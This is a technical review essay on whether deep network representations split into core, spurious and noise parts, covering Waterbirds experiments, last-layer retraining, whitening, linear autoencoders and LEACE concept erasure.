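# Do the representations of deep networks separate into core, spurious and noise components?

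## What it would mean for a representation to separate

Neural networks that classify images often rely on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what makes the label correct. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays. Many methods for repairing such classifiers assume that what a network has learned splits into a part that tracks the real basis of the label, a part that tracks the correlated pattern, and a remainder. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of trained networks, partly because they use "separate" for conditions of very different strength.

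In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that has become a common test case. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The training set has 4,795 images, with 95% of the waterbirds against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

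Bird type and background together define four groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. These sizes come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who swap the two bird types and the two backgrounds in their list. The labels here follow the original description.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on these pictures. The network converts each image, layer by layer, into a list of 2,048 numbers, the activations just before the output. This list is the image's representation, h. A linear output layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers, w·h plus a constant, and the sign of the sum decides between the two classes. Standard training adjusts all the network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training set, and that objective does not distinguish features of the bird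 from features of the background. A rule based on the background alone would classify 95% of the training images correctly and get all 240 exceptions wrong.

The trained network did better than that rule, but not by as much as its average suggests. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and background where the classifier does worst. The network made no errors on the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. These 2019 figures come from one network and serve here to define the problem.

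### The three-part formula

The assumption under dispute fits in one line:

h = U c + V s + N n

For Waterbirds, the core features c can be a single number, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The spurious features s can also be a single number, +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The noise n covers everything else in the picture that affects the activations, such as lighting or pose, and predicts neither bird type nor background. The columns of the matrices U, V and N are directions in the space of activations. When only the bird type changes, the 2,048 activations shift along the column of U. Changing a landbird to a waterbird adds twice that column, since c rises from −1 to +1.

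The formula alone constrains very little, because any vector satisfies it if n can absorb the remainder. Side conditions make it a substantive claim: the same U and V must apply to every image, the three contributions must add without interacting, n must contain no information about bird or background, and the columns must have some specified relation to one another. If these conditions hold, the output layer's weighted sum also splits, into (w·U)c + (w·V)s + (w·N)n. Repairing the classifier then means finding weights w for which w·V is zero and w·U is not. This is an easy linear algebra problem, which explains much of the assumption's appeal.

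Theoretical papers usually assume the split. The simplest version gives each component its own coordinates. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) write a data point as [Ba, y, δ], where a is the spurious attribute, B its strength, y the label standing in for the core feature, and δ random noise; they call this data model "widely accepted". *NeuronTune* (2025) concatenates a core block and a spurious block. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026) uses its data model because it "enables a clean separation between core and spurious features", and adds that the model also reflects key properties of real datasets.

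A looser version appears in the theory of domain generalisation, the study of classifiers that must work on data from sources absent in training. In *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) assume that the learned feature is a weighted sum, Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp, of an invariant (core) part and a spurious part. They also assume that the two parts are independent once the label is known, that both have the same variance within a class, and that the invariant part has lower entropy, or uncertainty, within a class. They prove that the entropy of Z within a class is then lowest exactly when a = 1 and b = 0, so penalising that entropy removes the spurious part. The proof is valid given these assumptions, but it offers no evidence that a trained network combines features by adding them. Nguyen and colleagues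 take the sum from blind source separation, the problem of recovering several signals from recordings of their mixture, and leave nonlinear mixing to future work.

### Grades of separation

A network with two neurons is enough to distinguish the grades. Let c and s each be +1 or −1, as above, with no noise.

The weakest grade requires only that each feature be decodable, meaning that a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can predict c from h, and another can predict s. The test has to use balanced data, in which the background doesn't predict the bird type. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier could predict the background with 95% accuracy from a representation that contained only the bird type, because the bird type predicts the background. Even on balanced data, this grade is weak. Suppose both neurons carry the same quantity, 2c + s, whose possible values are −3, −1, 1 and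 3. A threshold at zero recovers the bird type perfectly, and the best single threshold for the background is right 75% of the time, well above chance. Yet the core and spurious directions coincide, so no linear operation can delete one feature and keep the other.

Linear independence rules this case out. It requires that no nonzero combination of core directions equal a combination of spurious and noise directions. In h = (c + s, s), for example, the first neuron mixes bird and background, but subtracting the second neuron from it recovers c exactly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), an influential paper on learning features that hold across data sources, assumes this grade of separation in its generalisation theorem. There, a matrix mixes core and non-core variables to produce the observed data, and the theorem assumes that a second matrix can recover the core variables whatever values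 the others take. Such a matrix exists exactly when the core columns of the first matrix are linearly independent of one another and of the rest.

The same example fails the next grade, orthogonality, which requires the core and spurious directions to be at right angles. In h = (c + s, s), the core direction is (1, 0) and the spurious direction is (1, 1). Their overlap, the cosine of the angle between them, is about 0.71 rather than zero. Measuring along the core direction gives c + s, which equals zero for every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Removing the spurious direction first avoids this but shortens the core signal to 71% of its original length. At an overlap of 0.95, only 31% would remain. Without noise the loss is harmless, since one can scale the remainder back up. In a real network, scaling it up also scales up the noise that lies along it, so a separation that is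 possible mathematically may be useless in practice.

Under the strictest grade of separation, each neuron carries only one component. The core and spurious directions are then orthogonal because they involve different neurons, but directions can be orthogonal without meeting this condition. For example, if h = (c + s, c − s), the core direction (1, 1) and the spurious direction (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both neurons mix bird with background. Deleting the first neuron leaves c − s, which is zero for every picture whose background matches its bird. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, call a representation entangled when a single dimension encodes several features, such as animal fur and background lighting.

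Some repair methods need this grade of separation even where the accompanying theory does not emphasize it. Li and colleagues correct a network by shifting and rescaling each activation separately. In their data model, the optimal correction multiplies the spurious coordinate by zero and the core coordinate by one. In a trained network, the same operation can remove the background cleanly only if some neurons carry information about the background and none about the bird.

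A random rotation of the activation space can test whether components align with individual neurons. It preserves linear decodability, linear independence and every angle, but spreads each component over all the neurons. The "scrambled" problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) randomly rotate the data so that an algorithm has to learn a linear recombination of the variables and cannot simply select the right ones. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to pretrained networks by selecting promising neurons, then repeating the selection after a random rotation. If selection works less well after the rotation, the original neurons were at least partly aligned with the components.

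Two further senses of separation do not fit on this scale. One is based on location in the image. Darbinyan and colleagues outline the bird in each training picture and compute how strongly each pixel influences a given neuron. They then subtract the average influence of background pixels from that of bird pixels, so a high score marks a neuron that depends mainly on the bird. This method requires core and spurious features to occupy different places, as they do by construction in Waterbirds. In another dataset that Sagawa and colleagues use, the label is hair colour and the correlated attribute is gender, which an outline drawn on a face would not separate as cleanly.

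The other sense allows a nonlinear map. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, model an observation as x = f(z_c, z_e), where z_c are the core features and z_e are those whose link to the label varies between data sources. They avoid the word "spurious" because a feature that the label causes correlates with it for a genuine reason. Their only condition on f is that different features never produce the same observation, which guarantees that some function recovers both parts, but not that a linear layer can. With h = (cs, s), multiplying the two neurons returns c, but no linear classifier gets c right in more than 75% of balanced cases. This kind of separation therefore doesn't help a method that replaces only the output layer.

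### Two distinctions

Overlap describes the geometry of a representation, whereas correlation describes the data, and either can be high while the other is zero. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic model in which the core and spurious features lie on separate axes, so their overlap is zero. The share of examples in which the two features agree is set independently, to 90% in training and 50% in testing. (The paper also expresses this share as a coefficient, twice the share minus one, so 90% becomes 0.8.) Conversely, the representation (c + s, s) still has an overlap of 0.71 when bird and background are statistically independent. Wang and Jordan similarly note that disentangled features do not causally affect one another but may still be correlated. Collecting balanced data therefore removes the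 correlation but does not change the feature directions inside a frozen network.

Standard training can also produce a bad classifier when the components don't overlap at all. In a model with no overlap, Holstege and colleagues make the spurious coordinate five times as large as the core one and fit a logistic regression to 1,000 examples, with many noise coordinates available. The fit favours small weights, and adding one unit to the score takes a weight of about 1 on the core coordinate but only 0.2 on the spurious one. The fitted classifier therefore relies heavily on the spurious coordinate and uses the noise coordinates to memorise the examples that the spurious coordinate gets wrong.

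A representation can contain a feature that the network does not use. A feature is decodable if some set of weights extracts it, but the network uses it only if its own later layers respond to it. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrate this with a dataset named Dominoes, whose images have an easy spurious picture (a handwritten 0 or 1) in the top half and a harder core picture in the bottom half. When the halves agreed in 100% of training images, the network scored 0% worst-group accuracy. Yet for two of the three kinds of core picture they tried, handwritten digits and clothing, a new linear classifier fitted on balanced data extracted the core feature from that same network with high worst-group accuracy. At full agreement, it did not do so for the hardest kind, photographs of cars and trucks.

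Conversely, the background can be decodable from a representation even when the network doesn't use it. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify artificially coloured images of clothing, varying how closely the colour followed the label. A linear classifier could read the colour from the activations even when the colour was assigned at random and so was useless for the task. When they applied the same classifier to a summary of the network's input-output derivatives, which reflects what the later computation responds to, its accuracy depended on how relevant the colour was. (They call a feature "spurious" when the network represents it without using it, which is not the sense in this report.) Decoding the background from a representation is therefore weak evidence that the background drives the predictions.

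### Four views and where they part

One view is that standard training learns the core features intact but gives them the wrong weights, so it is enough to fit a new output layer on balanced data and leave the rest of the network unchanged (last-layer retraining). A second is that the components are spread across shared neurons but a linear map can still separate them. A third, more pessimistic view is that training entangles core and spurious features, so no later step can recover a clean core part. A fourth is that the activations alone do not determine which part is core, so identifying the split requires labels, data from several sources or some further assumption.

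The views differ on three questions. The first is whether results from toy models, where the components have their own coordinates from the start, apply to networks that had to learn their features. The second is how much the core and spurious components can overlap before reweighting loses the core signal along with the spurious one. The third is whether anyone can find the components in a network without labels that mark the spurious attribute.

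## The view that core features are learned intact and only misweighted

Kirichenko and colleagues make the main case that the output layer is at fault. In terms of the formula above, they hold that the representation already contains a strong core part, but standard training gives the output layer weights w that make w·V too large. Earlier researchers had often attributed the problem to poor representations and concluded that the whole network needs special training. If the output layer is at fault, it can be repaired in minutes on a single graphics processor.

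### Birds without backgrounds

One way to check whether a network has learned to recognise birds is to remove the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and a fourth only on birds against plain grey. All four started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network then classified ordinary test images and the same birds on grey.

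| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% agreement | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% agreement | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% agreement | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than 50 points as the correlation rose, while accuracy on grey backgrounds hardly changed. (On grey, the "worst group" is the harder of the two bird types.) The reverse task, naming the background, gave the same pattern. Networks trained on perfectly correlated images scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

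The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey images, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained at 95% agreement. Unfamiliar scenery alone can evidently lower accuracy by about 20 points, so low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network has learned a spurious correlation.

The networks' class score for a complete picture was also close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Kirichenko and colleagues infer from this, in the first version of their paper, that the network processes the two mostly independently. Additive scores fit the three-part formula, but the score is a single number at the output, and many arrangements of neurons could produce the same sum.

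### Refitting the output layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, begins with standard training on the full, imbalanced data. This stage needs no group labels. The user then discards the output layer, freezes the rest of the network and records its activations on held-out images.

The held-out images have to be balanced. The procedure keeps every image from the smallest group and draws an equal number at random from each of the others. After rescaling each activation to zero mean and unit variance, it fits a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. With labels y of +1 or −1, the fit minimises

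Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|

where the first sum runs over images and the second over activations. The second term is an ℓ1 penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero. Half of the validation data serves to choose its strength λ. The procedure then repeats the random draw and the fit ten times and averages the resulting weights.

The penalty matters because Waterbirds has only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging helped most on CelebA, the hair-colour dataset, where gender is the spurious attribute and blond men make up 1% of the training images. A single fit reached 85%, and an average of three reached 88.6%.

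Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two text datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic group.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
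|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average here weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background helps predict the label, so some drop in the average is expected. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. It scored 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Refitting one layer came close to or exceeded these scores on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it was three points lower.

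Retraining more of the network lowered worst-group accuracy, which dropped to 35.6% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images. A few hundred images are enough to weight existing features but not to learn new ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without the minority groups in the first stage, and these scored 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Refitting the output layer on balanced data that included the missing groups raised the scores to 89.9% and 89.0%. The CelebA result beat the 80.7% scored by a network that had trained on blond men and whose output layer was then refitted on those same training images. They explain that a network's activations for minority images it has trained on differ from its activations for new images of the same kind, so an output layer fitted to the training images works less well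 on new ones.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Waterbirds is an artificial problem, and the gains were smaller on correlations that occur naturally. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the output layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures of objects from nine broad classes, with each object pasted onto a random background. Predictions stayed the same for 92.4% of images when the background changed, compared with 87.5% after a refit on the original pictures. The share of predictions that matched the background's class rather than the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

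The texture experiment gives a clearer measure of how much of a network's reliance on texture is due to its output layer. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape in only 21.4% of cases. Refitting the output layer on stylised images, from which a style-transfer program had removed the original textures, raised this to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the stylised images raised the shape figure to 81.4%, so refitting the output layer achieved about a fifth of the gain from full training. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that full training remains preferable for maximising reliance on shape.

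### Where the core features come from

If the output layer is the main problem, special training methods should work mainly by improving the output weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the output layers of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, standard training gave 68.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO gave 90.6%. After refitting, standard training gave 91.1% and group DRO gave 90.0%. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, no special method beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had new output layers. Group DRO had apparently already found near-optimal output weights, since refitting did not improve its best networks except on a satellite dataset whose test images came from later years than its training images.

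Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly in line with average accuracy. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories and then on the standard version, did best, with 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. On the satellite images, which have 62 classes and look little like ImageNet photographs, the best figure was 50.6%.

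These comparisons also weaken the original evidence. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% after a refit, against 92.9% with Waterbirds training. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained only on the larger set, reached 94.0% without Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. That pretraining set has categories for many of the Waterbirds species, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. The Waterbirds result is therefore poor evidence that training on correlated data produces core features, and shows mostly that such training did not destroy the features pretraining had supplied.

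Networks that start from random weights test this view more directly, and their results are mixed. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, which they attribute to the small training set. Results on CelebA, which is much larger, support their view better. Refitting raised accuracy there from 39.8% to 85.0%, whereas a pretrained network without any CelebA training reached 73.1%.

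As a control for the Dominoes images described earlier, which place an easy digit above a harder picture, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone and then tried to decode the bottom picture from it. This worked 92.5% of the time for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles, although the network had never needed those features. At 100% agreement between the halves, networks trained on the complete images clearly beat the control only for digits, so their high decoding accuracy for clothing is not evidence that they learned about clothing. At 99% and 95% agreement, they beat the control on all three kinds of picture.

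Core features can therefore be learned more or less intact. On handwritten digits in five classes, each associated with a colour, a network trained without any correlation scored 94.5% in its worst group. Refitted networks scored 91.6% when colour and class had agreed in 95% of training images, 80.4% at 99.5% and 77.3% at 100%. A few exceptions to the correlation seem to be enough for a network to learn a usable core feature, but the feature's quality declines as the exceptions disappear.

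### Decodable but not necessarily separate

A successful refit shows only that some weighted sum of the activations predicts the core feature in every group, which is the weakest grade of separation set out above. A worst-group accuracy of 93% is compatible with the earlier example in which both neurons carry 2c + s. It is also compatible with neurons that carry c + s and c − s, since adding the two with equal weights gives 2c and cancels the background.

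Comparisons between training methods have the same limit, because two representations can support equally accurate output layers and still arrange their components differently. When Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't improve the features, they mean that it doesn't make the core feature easier to decode.

The refit also does not remove the spurious component, which other classifiers can still use if they are trained on the same frozen network. Izmailov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the background from Waterbirds representations and obtained about 91% worst-group accuracy. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of the networks as training went on.

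### Does retraining suffice?

The most direct challenge comes from medical images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure on Waterbirds, with similar gains, and on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their collection appear with a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create this missing fourth group for validation and testing.

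| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. Worst-group accuracy usually means the accuracy on whichever group is worst at the time. After retraining, that group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. By this measure the gain is 13.3 points rather than 21.4, and part of it came from the model classifying more benign lesions as malignant.

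After retraining, accuracy still depended on the patch. It was 18 points higher with a patch than without for benign lesions, and 13 points higher for malignant ones. A classifier that associated patches with benign lesions would be less accurate on malignant lesions with patches than without, so that association cannot fully explain the results. The pasted patches may look different from the real ones and give the output layer a new cue, though Le and colleagues do not test this.

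Le and colleagues also found individual neurons with large weights in the new output layer that responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when one was. They conclude that the retrained classifier's reasoning may still be flawed. However, these mixed neurons do not prove that the classifier still relies on the patch, because the output layer can combine several of them so that the patch cancels, as in the example of c + s and c − s. Le and colleagues also caution that their activation maps may be inaccurate and that the skin results may not extend to other datasets.

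Later work has mostly kept last-layer retraining but qualified the claim. Holstege and colleagues (2026) call last-layer methods sometimes insufficient but remarkably effective. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) treats last-layer retraining as the state of the art and builds on it to learn a separate weight for each example. Fitting only one layer makes it possible to compute the necessary gradients exactly with modest compute.

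Researchers have also asked why retraining works at all, since some had reported gains even when the held-out data was as imbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the explanation involved neural collapse, in which a network's representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. They found little sign of it on four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training.

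They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. A refitted output layer also performed much like a whole network trained at the same ratio, most closely on CivilComments. This supports the view that features learned from imbalanced data are nearly as useful as those learned from balanced data. The results also show that the benefit comes from the balance of the data, since retraining does not in itself tend to favour core features.

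Hill and colleagues used ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, the same networks as the 2022 experiments, so their results confirm the earlier findings but don't extend them to newer pretrained models. Izmailov and colleagues found a trend suggesting that stronger pretrained networks would score higher after a refit. Those scores would be harder to interpret, though, because the networks would already represent more of the core feature before any training on the correlated data.

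### Retraining with fewer group labels

Balancing the held-out set requires labels for the spurious attribute, which may be expensive to collect, or impossible if nobody knows what the attribute is. The simplest alternative is to balance only the classes. Hill and colleagues attribute much of this method's reported success to other causes. On Waterbirds, earlier experiments drew the held-out images from the validation set, where each bird type appears equally often on land and water. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poor choice of class-balancing method had weakened the networks used for comparison.

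Automatic feature reweighting uses the original network's mistakes in place of group labels. As Hill and colleagues describe it, each held-out example receives a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave the correct class, with a further correction for class size. At γ = 0, only the class correction remains. At γ = 4, for example, a waterbird on land with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as a waterbird on water with p = 0.95. If the network relies on the background, its mistakes fall mainly in the minority groups, and the weighting comes close to balancing the groups. Holstege and colleagues point out that the method still uses group labels on a validation set.

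O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, select examples by the network's uncertainty instead. They rank images by their score for a class, keep those near zero, group them by similarity of representation and fine-tune the output layer on the selected data. Their motivating case is a network trained on images in which squares tend to appear on the left. The link to position was not apparent from the six images with the highest score for "square". Of six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, and others showed squares elsewhere in the frame. A balanced set is meant to supply images like these, which break the correlation.

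Whitening, the approach of Holstege and colleagues, needs no labels for the spurious attribute and no selection of examples. It targets the preference for large coordinates described earlier. A standard penalty on the squared size of the weights equals Σ v_k²/λ_k, where λ_k is the variance of the representation along its kth principal direction and v_k is the weight on that direction after the direction is rescaled to unit variance. For the same v_k, a direction with 25 times the variance therefore adds one twenty-fifth as much to the penalty. Whitening rescales the representation so that all these variances are equal, which removes the preference.

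Their theorem gives the resulting weights for the synthetic model described earlier, with its enlarged spurious coordinate. It applies in the limit of many examples and even more noise coordinates. At the noise levels used in their simulations, the formula gives a weight of about 0.97 on the core coordinate and 0.004 on the spurious one. Even with its larger scale, the spurious coordinate contributes only about 2% as much to the score as the core coordinate.

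Holstege and colleagues also report gains on standard benchmarks, including when they add whitening to last-layer retraining on balanced data. But the method depends on spurious features having higher variance than core features. Whitening removes the advantage of all high-variance directions, so when the core feature has the higher variance, whitening removes a helpful preference for it.

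## The view that the components are mixed but a linear map can part them

A successful refit shows only that the core feature is decodable. The second view makes the stronger claim that the core, spurious and noise directions are linearly independent, even though they involve the same neurons. If so, multiplying the representation by a fixed matrix can give each component its own block of numbers, which a user can then keep or delete. Some researchers have tried to build these blocks, and others to delete the spurious one.

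### Neurons that respond to the background

Darbinyan and colleagues used three frozen networks, none of them fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Two of them, a ResNet-50 and the larger RegNetY, were convolutional networks trained on labelled images. The third was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The baseline was a linear classifier fitted to the ordinary training images with no penalty on its weights.

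Before building any blocks, they checked whether some neurons already carried only one component. For each neuron, they averaged the score described earlier over the training set. They call this score "spuriousness", although it is high for neurons that depend mainly on the bird. They then fitted a new classifier to only the highest-scoring neurons.

Keeping 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. In RegNetY, keeping 350 of 7,392 raised it from 83.5% to 88.0%. After a random rotation of the activations, selection worked significantly worse when keeping up to 250 neurons in ResNet-50 and up to 150 in RegNetY. The components in these two networks therefore align with individual neurons to some extent. The alignment is far from complete, because even the best selection left ResNet-50 about 15 points below a classifier fitted to balanced data.

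DINOv2 had no distinct background neurons. Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring neurons lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700, nearly all of its neurons, made no difference, with or without a rotation. The scores also varied less from neuron to neuron than in ResNet-50, which suggests that most neurons in DINOv2 mix bird and background. Yet DINOv2 had the best baseline of the three networks, so a representation can support a fairly robust classifier without separate neurons for each component.

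### A linear autoencoder with three parts

Darbinyan and colleagues then looked for a linear map that would do what selecting neurons could not. They trained an autoencoder, a model that re-encodes its input and then reconstructs the input from the code. Its linear encoder turns h into a label part h_y, a background part h_b and a remainder h_n, whose lengths add up to the length of h. One linear classifier predicts the bird type y from h_y, another predicts the background b from h_b, and a linear decoder rebuilds h from all three parts. Training minimises

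L = CE(ŷ, y) + CE(b̂, b) + 10‖ĥ − h‖ + 50 HSIC(h_y, h_b)

where hats mark predictions and reconstructions. The two cross-entropy terms (CE) penalise wrong predictions of bird and background. The reconstruction term discourages the encoder from discarding information, so whatever predicts neither label has to go into the remainder. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures statistical dependence between the label part and the background part.

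On the original training set, the HSIC term would penalise the correct separation. Bird and background match in 95% of those images, so a label part that tracked only the bird and a background part that tracked only the background would be strongly dependent. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups had equal weight, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. This step requires a group label for every training image, but not outlines of the birds.

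The table gives worst-group accuracy for linear classifiers fitted to different parts of the representation. For the last row, Darbinyan and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on separate portions of the balanced test set to estimate the best achievable result.

| Input to the classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Best-scoring neurons | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
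| Label part | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Label part, 20 principal components | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Whole representation, balanced data | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the data varies most. It lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3% when applied to the whole ResNet-50 representation, because the directions of highest variance usually contain the background. This fits the premise behind whitening. It helped when applied to the label part, probably because the encoder had reduced the variance along the background directions and left most of it along the core ones.

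The DINOv2 results support this view best. Selecting neurons did not help there, but a linear map brought the classifier to within about a point of the balanced-data result. The ResNet-50 gains are larger but harder to interpret. A classifier fitted to all three parts together scored about 6 points higher than one fitted to the original representation, even though an invertible linear encoder does not change which linear classifiers are possible. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the encoder lost some information, part of which happened to be about the background. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from separating the components.

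The balanced-data figure is also not a ceiling, because a comparable ResNet-50 reached 88.2% in the last-layer experiments described earlier, after a refit with a penalty on the weights. The autoencoder is therefore more useful as evidence about how the representation is arranged than as a way to repair a classifier. That evidence is indirect, since Darbinyan and colleagues judge the separation by worst-group accuracy and do not measure how much of the background can still be decoded from the label part. It also comes from a single, artificial dataset.

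### Deleting the spurious direction

Concept removal is a simpler approach that deletes only the spurious component. Much of this work is meant to remove gender or other sensitive attributes from representations of text. In iterative null-space projection (INLP), the user fits a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction of its weight vector w from each representation h by replacing h with h − w(w·h)/‖w‖². The user repeats this procedure on the new representations until no linear classifier can predict the attribute.

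Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repetition with a formula. Their goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. A representation has this property exactly when its mean is the same for both values of the attribute. For Waterbirds, let g be the mean representation of images with water minus the mean representation of images with land. With μ as the overall mean and Σ as the covariance matrix, the LEACE formula for an attribute with two values reduces to

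r(h) = h − g · [gᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [gᵀΣ⁻¹g]

This removes the single direction g. Of all the linear maps (plus a constant) that achieve guardedness, it changes the representations least in mean squared distance.

### Why erasing the background removes part of the bird

For example, let h = cu + sv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors in the core and spurious directions. The features c and s are each +1 or −1 equally often and agree in 95% of training images, so their correlation is 0.9. Among images with water (s = 1), c averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the mean representation is v + 0.9u. The mean for land is the same vector with the sign reversed. The difference between the means therefore points along v + 0.9u, and its bird component is nearly as large as its background component.

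The squared length of v + 0.9u is 1.81. Projecting this direction out removes 0.81/1.81, or about 45%, of the squared length of u. It removes 1/1.81 of the squared length of v, which leaves about 45% of the background direction in place. Up to scale, what remains is the single quantity c − 0.9s:

| Image | c − 0.9s |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.9 |
| Landbird on land | −0.1 |
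| Landbird on water | −1.9 |

In the training data, the average over images with water is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0, and the same holds for land, so the erasure has worked as intended. In balanced data, the average is −0.9 for water and +0.9 for land, so the background is decodable again, with its sign reversed.

The LEACE formula also leaves (c − 0.9s)u, and knowing the background of every image would not help. Belrose and colleagues give a version for that case, which subtracts whatever a linear regression on the background explains. Here that is s(v + 0.9u), which again leaves (c − 0.9s)u. Both versions have this problem because they aim to make the background unpredictable in data where the bird type predicts it.

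The failure in this example comes from the correlation between bird and background, not from entanglement, since u and v are at right angles. If bird and background agreed in only 50% of images, the difference of means would point along v alone, and erasure would remove exactly the background. So if erasure damages the core feature in a real network, that is not evidence that the network has entangled it with the spurious one.

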